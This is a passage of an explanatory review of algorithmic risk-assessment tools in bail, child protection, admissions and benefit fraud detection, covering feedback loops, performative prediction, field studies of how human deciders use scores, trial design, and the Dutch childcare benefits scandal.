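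Participants were also poor judges of when to rely on the score. The more confident they were in their predictions, the less accurate they tended to be, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. Of the 156 people who described their strategy, the ten who simply followed the score did best and the nine who ignored it did worst.

### Better forecasts and stricter decisions

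A judge has to forecast the risk a defendant poses and weigh that risk against the defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked whether a score changes only the forecast or also how much weight people give to risk. If it also changes the weight, using the score changes policy without a vote.

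This is hard to measure, because asking people to estimate risk before they decide will make them think more about risk. The researchers split the tasks between different people to avoid this. Of 2,140 online participants, about a quarter estimated risks and the rest made decisions, either to release or jail a defendant or to approve or reject a government loan for home improvements. Some people in each group saw a score, which was a percentage with no recommendation. The researchers then used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the decision-makers had perceived. They calculated these averages separately for people who saw the score and people who did not.

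In the loan task, the score lowered people's average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, but the rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1 per cent without the score and 23.1 per cent with it. People who saw the score were stricter at the same perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent had an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8 per cent chance with it. When the researchers simulated the score changing only the estimates, rejections fell to 14.9 per cent. When they included the extra caution, the simulated rate was 23.2 per cent, so the caution added 8.3 rejections per 100 applications.

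In the bail task, the score made people respond more strongly to differences in risk. It made them 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant at a perceived risk of 30 per cent, and 8.7 points more likely at 60 per cent. In the simulation, this change reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether a court cares more about the number of people it jails or the difference between groups.

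The participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score gave risk more weight than those who had not, but expressed less support for basing decisions on it. A court that surveyed its judges about a new tool's effect could get a similarly misleading answer.

A difference in pay might also explain part of the loan result. The people who estimated risk could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy, while the decision-makers received only the fixed payment. If the decision-makers gave the score less attention as a result, their own estimates of default fell by less than 14 points, and some of their apparent caution was inattention. This would matter less for the bail result, where the score hardly changed the average estimate. All the participants were also laypeople working from brief profiles, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

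### When the score hardly matters

These mechanisms operate only if the decision-maker responds to the output. Lee and colleagues tested whether this happens in real decisions at a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that used the same facts about applicants and were about equally accurate, but trained them on slightly different past data. More than 70 per cent of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

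An applicant who got the more favourable score was not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the models disagreed widely. This is reassuring about predictive multiplicity, since the arbitrary differences between the models mostly did not affect the officer's decisions.

The officers had essays, recommendation letters and the applicant's school record, and the university used the score to help them set priorities, not as a cut-off. A caseworker who sees only a score of 63 has no comparable information. The experiment also compared one score with another and had no group without a score, so it can't rule out that having any score changed how officers read applications. A decision-maker who doesn't respond to small differences in a score also gets little benefit from a good score.

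In other settings, decision-makers do respond, but unevenly. When Kentucky's bail reform introduced a recommended default based on risk scores, judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### How a feedback loop works

In a feedback loop, a system's past decisions produce the data it is next trained on. Policing is the standard example. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur. When they ran its algorithm on past records of drug crime in Oakland, California, it marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots. The arrests police make in such hotspots become training data for the next forecast. Because the study used past records, it shows where the program would have sent police,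 not what officers did.

Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved why such a loop can run away. Their model is an urn of coloured balls, a common device in probability theory. With invented figures for two neighbourhoods, North and South, it works like this:

1. The urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, 60 for North and 40 for South.
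2. Each morning the software draws a ball at random, police patrol the neighbourhood it stands for, and the ball goes back.
3. If the officers discover a crime, they record it, which adds a ball for that neighbourhood.
4. The next morning's draw uses the new contents of the urn.

Nobody records crimes in the neighbourhood that the police did not visit.

Suppose first that both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a crime. On an average day, the police add 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 balls for North and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for South. North therefore supplies 60 per cent of the new records, the same share as in the old ones. Luck in the early days can shift the split in either direction, but nothing draws it back towards half and half, so the records will continue to show a difference in crime that does not exist.

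Suppose North really does have twice as much crime, and a patrol discovers a crime 60 per cent of the time there and 30 per cent of the time in South. The daily additions are then 0.36 for North and 0.12 for South, so 75 per cent of the new records come from North, although it has 67 per cent of the crime. That sends more patrols to North, which raises its share of the records again. By the time the urn holds about 2,400 balls, roughly nine in ten will be North's. Its share keeps growing towards 100 per cent, so eventually almost all patrols go to North, even though a third of the crime is in South.

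Each part of this system would pass a test on its own. The records are true, the software reproduces them faithfully, and the officers go where it sends them and record what they find. If an auditor compared the forecasts with newly recorded crime, the forecasts would look accurate, because they determine where the police record crime.

Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where the police are, and this slows the loop. If residents also report a crime on 60 per cent of days in North and 30 per cent in South, North's share of the patrols settles at about 73 per cent, which is much better than 100 but still above the true 67. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in general, reported crimes weaken the effect without removing it.

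Their remedy changes the data that go into the software, not the software itself. When officers discover a crime, the office adds it to the urn only some of the time, and less often if the neighbourhood gets many patrols. With two neighbourhoods, the probability of adding a crime should equal the other neighbourhood's share of the patrols. At the 60–40 split, North then gains 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 balls a day and South gains 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072. This two-to-one ratio matches the ratio of crime, and it stays the same at any other split.

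The remedy works only if the office knows how likely each neighbourhood was to get a patrol and officers who are present notice crime equally well in both places. If officers search more people in North once they arrive, the corrected records will still overstate crime there.

A benefit office that investigates only flagged claims is in the same position as the police, because it finds overpayments only among those claims. Errors in hiring can be harder to correct, because a company never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done and has no equivalent of the calls police get from residents.

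### Predictions that change what they predict

The police patrols changed which crimes were recorded. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, presents a general theory of this effect.

Imagine a bank whose borrowers would default 5 per cent of the time at the ordinary interest rate. The bank charges more when it forecasts more defaults, and higher payments push some people into default. Suppose that each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the default rate:

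default rate = 5 + 0.5 × forecast

If the bank starts with a forecast of 5 per cent, 7.5 per cent of borrowers default. When the bank retrains the model on these results, the forecast rises to 7.5 per cent and 8.75 per cent of borrowers default. The forecast and the default rate rise more slowly with each round, and both settle at 10 per cent. The forecast is then correct, but it causes half of the defaults.

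Perdomo and his co-authors call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, chiefly that outcomes do not respond too strongly to the predictions. In the bank's case, each extra point in the forecast must raise the default rate by less than one point. If it raised the rate by more, the forecasts would keep rising with every round of retraining.

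A stable model can still lead to bad results. The bank's model at 10 per cent would pass any test of accuracy, yet its borrowers would have been better off if the bank had charged everyone the ordinary rate. Acting on predictions can also make a useful model look inaccurate. If a court telephones the defendants its tool rates as likely to miss their hearing, and they turn up, the records will show false positives.

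### Is the mistake to predict individuals at all?

If harm can come from the label, the threshold, the reviewer and the next round of training, fixing one source may leave the others in place. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan draw a stronger conclusion in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They criticize any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that such systems usually fail by the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers use to promote them.

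The four researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, including COMPAS, and found that the same objections applied to all of them. Some are familiar, such as labels that do not measure what the deployer cares about and training data that do not match the people the system will meet. They also argue that a person's future is much less predictable than developers suggest, and that people have little chance to contest a forecast about themselves. Because redesign does not easily remove these problems, they want developers to have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

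Their most distinctive objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court that knows which defendants are likely to miss a hearing still doesn't know whether jail, a bus ticket or a phone call would work best. It may not need the prediction at all, because it can send everybody a reminder. In a New York City trial that Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah published in 2020, text-message reminders reduced missed court appearances by about a fifth.

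The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, which Barocas and Narayanan wrote with Moritz Hardt, argues that software should have to match an organisation's whole decision procedure, not a single official. Hiring, credit and benefit decisions have seldom rested on one person's private judgement. Because individuals are unreliable, organisations surround these decisions with rules fixed in advance, a duty to give reasons, and a right of appeal. Some defend automated decisions on the grounds that someone has to decide, human minds are as opaque as any model, and models are often demonstrably less biased. The chapter rejects this defence because it compares software with an individual instead of the whole procedure.

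The chapter also distinguishes three kinds of automation. An organisation can turn a written rule into code, train a model to imitate judgements its staff have made, or let a computer find a new rule in data about outcomes. The third kind of rule is the only one that nobody, whether a legislator or a caseworker, has adopted on its merits.

This answer is persuasive about what to compare, but it settles less than it seems to. The chapter concedes that bureaucracies can be as capricious and inscrutable as individuals. The judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study worked within a legal procedure, but most of them did worse than a simple points system. Some of the objections also apply to systems that make no predictions. In one of the chapter's own examples, from the home-care software in Arkansas, an assessor who had to enter whether a client had any foot problems answered that there were none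 because the client was an amputee.

Judging the harm from a model also requires comparing it with what the office would do without it. The benefit office from the first section, with 10,000 claims and 500 overpayments, flags 800 claims at a threshold of 60 and finds 350 overpayments. If it picked 800 claims at random, it would find about 40 and would investigate 760 people whose claims were correct, compared with 450 under the model. Random selection would spread the burden evenly and produce records that no earlier decision has distorted, but it would also lead to about 310 more needless investigations and miss about 310 more overpayments.

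That invented model is a good one, but Rotterdam's was only 50 per cent better than chance, so the city would have lost far less by giving it up. The case against prediction is therefore strong when the model barely improves on a random draw, or when an office can offer everyone the same help without a forecast. It is weaker for bail, because under US law judges often have to consider what a defendant will do if released, and they will have to make that prediction with or without the software.

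## Do human deciders correct a model's errors or add their own?

The four views first disagree about the person who can override the output. If people defer too much, a model's errors should pass into the decision unchanged, and if they overrule sound models badly, decisions should be worse than the output alone. Offices that keep a human reviewer hope she will catch the model's errors and leave the rest alone. Laboratory experiments such as Green and Chen's can isolate each kind of human mistake, but they can't show which is more common at work. Studies of real decisions in child protection, courts and a university have found evidence of correction, of added disparity, and of almost no effect.

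### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

When someone phones the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016, the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One of its models estimates how likely a child is to be placed in care outside the home, and another estimates how likely the hotline is to receive another report about the child. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the report also carries the label "mandatory screen-in", although the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

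For a time, some of the tool's scores were wrong because the database queries that fed it returned zeros for values that were not zero, which left parts of a family's history out of the calculation. This accident was valuable because no researcher could ethically feed false scores to a child-protection hotline. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to workers. Their data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, before and after the tool was introduced, and exclude reports that the law required the county to investigate.

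The clearest result concerns reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30 per cent of the rest. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15 per cent of those in the second, which mostly supported the workers' choices. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, a displayed score more than 12 points too low made no visible difference to the chance of an investigation.

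Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated only 57 per cent of the reports that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66 per cent of all reports with that label. But in the lower bands, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose scores were right. Their corrections therefore did more to protect children at risk than to spare families needless visits.

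All of this happened while the workers were paying attention to the tool. After the county introduced it, the share of reports investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports that warranted the mandatory label.

A "correct" score in this study is the one the model would have given with the right data, which may still be wrong about the child. The workers, who could look up the right data in the county's records, showed that they could catch a data fault. That is easier than noticing that a model has learned from a distorted label. The workers' decisions may also have influenced the corrected scores, because the recalculation came later, when some details, such as the identity of the alleged perpetrator, had changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that this moved the scores much. But if an investigation brought out the new details, some scores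 rose because a worker had screened the family in, and the workers would look more perceptive than they were.

### What the racial gap was compared with

Allegheny is also the source of a widely repeated figure. Lee and colleagues, for instance, cite research in which the county's workers narrowed the gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children from 20 to 9 percentage points. The 20 points come from a simulation of what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk and no others, so the figure does not describe a change over time.

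The researchers later received corrected records from the county and repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give these screen-in rates:

| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
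| Simulated rule based on the tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers kept most of the tool's disparity out of their decisions, but they hardly reduced the disparity that already existed. The simulated rule would also have led to more investigations overall, covering 58 per cent of all children, and a higher cut-off might have produced a smaller gap. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Black children were 36 per cent more likely than white children to be investigated under the rule, compared with 16 per cent more likely under the workers.

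The corrected records reversed another result. In the original analysis, the rule was correct for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent, judged by the outcomes the tool was built to predict. In the new analysis, the rule was correct for 48.4 per cent and the workers for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is more accurate. A cleaner way of identifying each child and different exclusions were enough to reverse the ranking, which is a reason for caution about any small difference in accuracy between people and software.

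### A trial that followed children to hospital

A randomised trial in Colorado provides better evidence that people and a model can improve on each other. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a large county where teams of about five social workers meet each morning to decide which reports to investigate. Over 17 months, the teams could consult a model's score for a random selection of families but not for the others. The trial covered 4,681 children, and each family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

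The score, again from 1 to 20, estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the household's past contact with the agency. Its inputs did not include the new allegation, so the team always had a central fact that the model lacked.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the model nor the social workers had produced. Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries, though this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect just met it (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six measures in advance but not the index, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

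With the score, the teams investigated different families but, oddly, not more families overall or more with high scores. The children they chose to investigate were more often those who later needed hospital care. The teams also wrote more in their notes about who lived in the household and what had recently changed, which may explain the different choices. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. In their simulations, investigating by score alone would have protected children less well than the teams did with the score.

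The tool seems to have corrected a racial disparity in the teams' decisions. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a child who was not Black. With the tool, the difference almost disappeared. However, the size of the change is very uncertain, because only 170 children in the trial were Black and one of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

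### Kentucky: the same forecast, with a recommendation added

Kentucky's judges set bail by telephone. A court officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides within a few minutes. In 2011 the officer could also report a risk level from a 12-question checklist (reproduced in McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). A pending case added seven points, a previous felony conviction added one, and a total of 14 or more meant high risk. From 8 June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, so judges received a new recommendation without a more accurate forecast.

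Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants spared money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. It barely changed for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation. The law also required judges to hear the risk level, which some had previously skipped. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 per cent rise in lenient decisions for defendants just under the cut-off to the recommendation alone.

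Why would a judge who already knew that a defendant was a moderate risk change her mind? Albright's answer is blame. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she sets bail that he can't pay, nobody will ever know whether he would have behaved. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed for it > chance that bail keeps him in jail × cost to her of jailing him

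Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 15 per cent chance of misconduct if released, and the blame would lose her 20 units of reputation. Her expected loss from releasing him is 3 units. Bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping him in jail, which she counts as a loss of 4 units, so her expected loss from setting bail is 2 units and she sets it. If a recommendation from the legislature halves the blame, her expected loss from releasing him falls to 1.5 units and she lets him go, even though her forecast of misconduct has not changed.

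The study shows that recommendations don't work only by informing judges, since this one gave them almost no new information. It doesn't directly test whether judges followed the recommendation to avoid blame. Some may have accepted the legislature's view of what bail is for, and others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason, even though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. But Albright cites New York judges who told courtrooms that the law had forced them to release people, which at least shows that judges care who gets blamed.

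An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), examined the effect by race. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, and a gap of about 10 points opened between white and Black defendants with the same recommendation.

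Most of this gap did not come from judges who treated their own Black and white defendants differently. Once Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law in a different way, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges in counties with many Black defendants simply followed the recommendation less. An auditor who looked for prejudice one judge at a time would have found little, although the inequality across the state was real. (Albright suggests that a recommendation may offer less political cover in racially mixed places, which nobody has tested.)

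The Kentucky study is evidence that judges added disparity, but not clearly that they added error. It compares decisions, not what defendants did afterwards, so it can't show whether the judges who didn't follow the recommendation were wrong about the defendants.

### Virginia: judges with another purpose

Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing in felony cases, and the judges used them. In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. But reoffending did not clearly fall, and the judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. The final version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), also reports no detectable reduction in imprisonment. Stevenson's summary for a Harvard lecture (HDSI, 2021) adds that the state had explicitly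 told judges to use the tool to reduce prison numbers. It also mentions racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them.

As Lee and colleagues note, the judges systematically departed from the tool by being lenient with young defendants who had high scores. Young people do reoffend more often, so this was a mistake by the tool's standard. But a judge may consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, so youth can count towards a shorter sentence even though it raises the risk of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac interpret the pattern as a sign that judges had other objectives. A more accurate forecast would not resolve a disagreement about objectives.

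A tool can therefore change who goes to prison without meeting its sponsors' goals, and a state that tracks only whether judges consult the score would count the tool as a success.

### One judge in Wisconsin

The trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, is the most direct test of a risk tool in court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' criminal justice decisions. The tool uses nine facts, including the defendant's age and previous convictions, to give separate ratings for the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return. The judge saw the ratings and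 recommendation in a random half of cases.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Randomisation let them work around the problem of selective labels.

Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and the judge gives 750 in each half a signature bond. In the half without the tool, 600 of the 750 behave and 150 misbehave. In the half with it, 610 behave and 140 misbehave. Let G be the unknown number in each half who would behave if given a signature bond. G is about the same in both halves because defendants were assigned at random. The judge errs either by giving a signature bond to someone who misbehaves or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved.

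- Without the tool, the mistakes are 150 + (G − 600) = G − 450.
- With the tool, they are 140 + (G − 610) = G − 470.

The judge makes 20 fewer mistakes with the tool, whatever G is. The researchers can therefore learn whether the tool reduces her mistakes, even though they can't learn how often she is wrong.

In the real data, seeing the tool's recommendation did not produce a statistically significant change in the judge's mistakes for any of the three outcomes. She agreed with the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and about 75 per cent after seeing it, and she set cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases either way.

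Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by recommending cash bail for many people who would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in another city did worse than the tool, but the two studies count mistakes differently. Only about 5 per cent of the Dane County defendants went on to a new violent offence, so if every mistake counts the same, a court could beat both the judge and the tool on that outcome by giving everybody a signature bond. A plain count of mistakes therefore favours whoever is more lenient, and the judge imposed cash bail in a quarter of cases while the tool recommended it in over a third. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges with their tool at equal release rates. The Dane County tool may rank defendants well but recommend cash bail at too low a threshold.

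The trial also evaluates only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, and that judge's habits could explain a result in either direction.

### How little the admissions result can exclude

The university admissions experiment described earlier also found that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions. Its two models put 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Officers admitted 4.4 per cent of these applicants when they saw the more favourable score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the less favourable one.

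The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance, but the data would also fit a true difference of up to about one point. That would be a considerable advantage when only four applicants in a hundred get in. The two scores were also often close, with an average gap of only about two tenths when they differed. The experiment is good evidence that officers did not let the score decide, but weaker evidence that the score made no difference to an applicant near the margin.

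Studies of courts show a similar pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's experience suggests that a recommendation may influence judges when a forecast does not.

### Why the results differ

The most attractive explanation is that people have information the model lacks. The hotline workers had the phone call and the county's records, the Colorado teams had the new allegation, and the admissions officers had recommendation letters. De-Arteaga and colleagues also stress that Allegheny's workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and they wonder whether people hired later would do as well. But they base this account on conversations with staff and their own analysis, because they could not change the workplace experimentally. The explanation fits the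 cases but remains untested, because nobody in these studies took information away from some deciders and left it with others.

Extra information helps people correct a model's error only if it bears on that particular error. A worker can see from a file that a family has a long history when the score implies none, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will miss a future court date. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where somebody could in principle find the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where nobody can. Allegheny's tool makes forecasts, but workers could detect its fault by checking a file.

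Decisions made quickly are not consistently worse. Kentucky's judges and the Colorado teams both had a few minutes to decide, but the Colorado teams did much better with their tool. The teams could divide the work, though, with one person searching the records while another took notes. Grimon and Mills found that the tool reduced disparities more in larger teams, but the county did not assign team sizes at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways.

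**Obstacles to overriding.** Stricter formal requirements for overriding a recommendation didn't consistently go with fewer overrides either. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval, yet workers declined to investigate a third of the reports labelled mandatory. Kentucky required only a few words, yet its recommendation still changed many decisions. None of the field studies varied the obstacle itself, but Beck and colleagues did in an online experiment and found that extra effort discouraged both good and bad corrections.

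Incentives could explain why Allegheny's hotline workers caught scores that were too low but let many that were too high stand. A worker who wrongly dismisses a report risks a child's death, while one who wrongly accepts it causes a stressful visit that few outsiders will hear about. Elected judges face a similar imbalance, since the public sees a crime committed by someone they released but not a needless detention. The explanation is plausible in both cases, but Albright's test shows only that something other than information influenced the judges.

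**A score or a default.** Kentucky provides a test of whether adding a recommendation to a score matters. It kept its forecast and added a recommendation, and decisions changed. This is consistent with the admissions experiment, in which the score came with no recommendation and changing the score had little effect. But a recommendation doesn't always have a large effect. The judge in Dane County received one and hardly changed her decisions. She had already agreed with the tool in 70 per cent of cases, whereas most Kentucky judges had not been doing what the state's recommendation called for.

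The studies also disagree partly because they measured different things. The Allegheny study measured agreement with a recalculated score, the Kentucky study measured the treatment of people at equal risk, the Dane County trial measured mistakes about conduct, and the Colorado trial measured injuries to children. The same deciders could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

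### Designing a trial for people who change

People adapt to a tool, which complicates even the randomised trials. They may learn when to doubt it, stop checking it, or forget how to manage without it, and each of these changes what a trial measures.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They separate four effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for a benefit office:

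| Caseworker's past use of the tool | Tool available for this claim | Wrong decisions per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 20 |
| None | Yes | 14 |
| A year | Yes | 18 |
| A year | No | 24 |

The immediate effect is the change when a caseworker first uses the tool, here six fewer mistakes (14 against 20). The habituation effect is the further change after a year of use, with the tool still available, here four more mistakes (18 against 14). Their sum is the global effect, two fewer mistakes, which is what the office would gain by adopting the tool permanently. The skilling effect is the difference between an experienced user who has lost the tool and a caseworker who never used it, here four more mistakes (24 against 20).

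Many trials give the tool to a decider for some cases and withhold it for others. If everyone in this office had grown used to the tool, such a trial would find 18 mistakes with it and 24 without it, a reduction of six. The true reduction is two, and the other four appear only because the caseworkers have become worse at working alone. A trial could also understate the benefit if caseworkers learned from the tool and applied the lesson to claims they handled without it.

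The trials in Colorado and Dane County both had this structure. Grimon and Mills looked for signs of adaptation and found similar benefits in the first three quarters of their trial, with wide margins of error. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the tool in one case affected the next, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

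Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomises deciders instead of cases. One group has the tool throughout and another never has it. Members of a third group start using it at different dates, and members of a fourth begin with it and lose it at different dates. Three effects can then be measured on any given day. The immediate effect is the difference between new users and people who have never had the tool, the habituation effect is the difference between long-standing users and new ones, and the skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the tool and those who never had it.

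Each comparison in this design uses only some of the deciders, so the estimates are less precise, and a court with one judge could not use the design. It also assumes that one decider's experience with the tool doesn't affect another's decisions. Colorado's teams would break that assumption, because about 170 workers rotated through them and discussed every family together. A county could randomise whole offices instead, but it would need many of them. The method also assumes that the software stays the same, but many developers retrain theirs. So far the method is supported by mathematics and simulations, not by a completed field trial.

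Even a trial of this kind would show only whether a tool helps over time, not why deciders in one place correct it while those in another add disparities. To learn why, an office would also have to vary the suspected causes. It could show some caseworkers only a score and others the same score with a recommendation, or require a supervisor's signature for overrides in half of its branches. It would also need an outcome that neither the software nor the caseworkers produce, such as the hospital records in Colorado. Planting false scores in live cases would be wrong, so evidence about how people handle a broken model will have to come from accidental faults. Allegheny County told researchers about its own, but De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that such openness is uncommon even though the faults are common.

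## What three benefit scandals show about system faults and human faults

Governments in the Netherlands, Australia and the US state of Michigan used software to find wrongly paid benefits, and they pursued hundreds of thousands of people who owed nothing or far less than officials demanded. Trials of risk scores usually change one thing at a time, but these programmes changed several at once. They also had no control groups, so any account of what would otherwise have happened is an inference. Still, courts and inquiries have examined all three closely enough that it is worth asking whether an accurate system would have prevented the harm, and whether careful decision-makers would have.

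A careful decider here is a caseworker who has the file, enough time and the freedom to weigh the evidence, but cannot change the law. That limit matters because some of the damage came from rules no caseworker could have set aside.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes families who fell into debt, lost their homes or broke up after the authority demanded its money back. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

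From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority ran a risk model every month before it paid childcare and rent benefits. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones, and caseworkers checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch nationality received higher scores. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority.

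Caseworkers made every decision themselves, but the system did not show them which facts had produced a score. They knew only that an application ranked among the riskiest, so they could not see that nationality had contributed to the score and allow for it. Amnesty International adds that the authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of pursuing them, which gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not its suspicions were correct.

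The worst damage came after a check. A check might find that a parent had forgotten to sign the contract with the childcare provider, or had paid her share of the fees late or not quite in full. Until late 2019 the authority interpreted the law to mean that such a parent was entitled to none of the benefit, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nursery charges €15,000 a year, the benefit covers €13,500, and the parent pays €1,300 of the remaining €1,500. Because she is €200 short, the authority reclaims the full €13,500, payable at once. If the authority also decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it could refuse her a personal payment plan. In some periods, a debt above a certain size was enough for that finding.

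In December 2024 the government published a study that bears on how much of this the model caused. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* ("Results of the research into the consequences of manual handling") is by the benefits office, which was part of the tax authority when the model was in use. The model had selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and caseworkers had cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The study examined whether caseworkers had treated these applicants more harshly than people selected in other ways.

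Staff who had never handled the model's cases went through 2,400 files, half of them selected by the model, and recorded each step without judging it. Two outside professors checked the design and the results. For childcare benefit, the comparison group consisted of people whom the office had checked because they received large amounts:

| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
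|---|---|---|
| Caseworker wrote to ask for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Applicant sent no reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Caseworker then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Caseworker telephoned the applicant or someone else | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Caseworker marked the applicant for a manual check of every later change | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
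| Government later recognised the applicant as a victim of the scandal | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The office treated the two groups similarly, and often poorly. The law required a reminder before the office stopped a benefit for missing information, but most people in both groups never got one. The only clear disadvantage for applicants selected by the model was that they were marked for later checks more often, and this rarely led to new demands for evidence. The office concluded that nothing indicated harsher treatment of people the model had selected.

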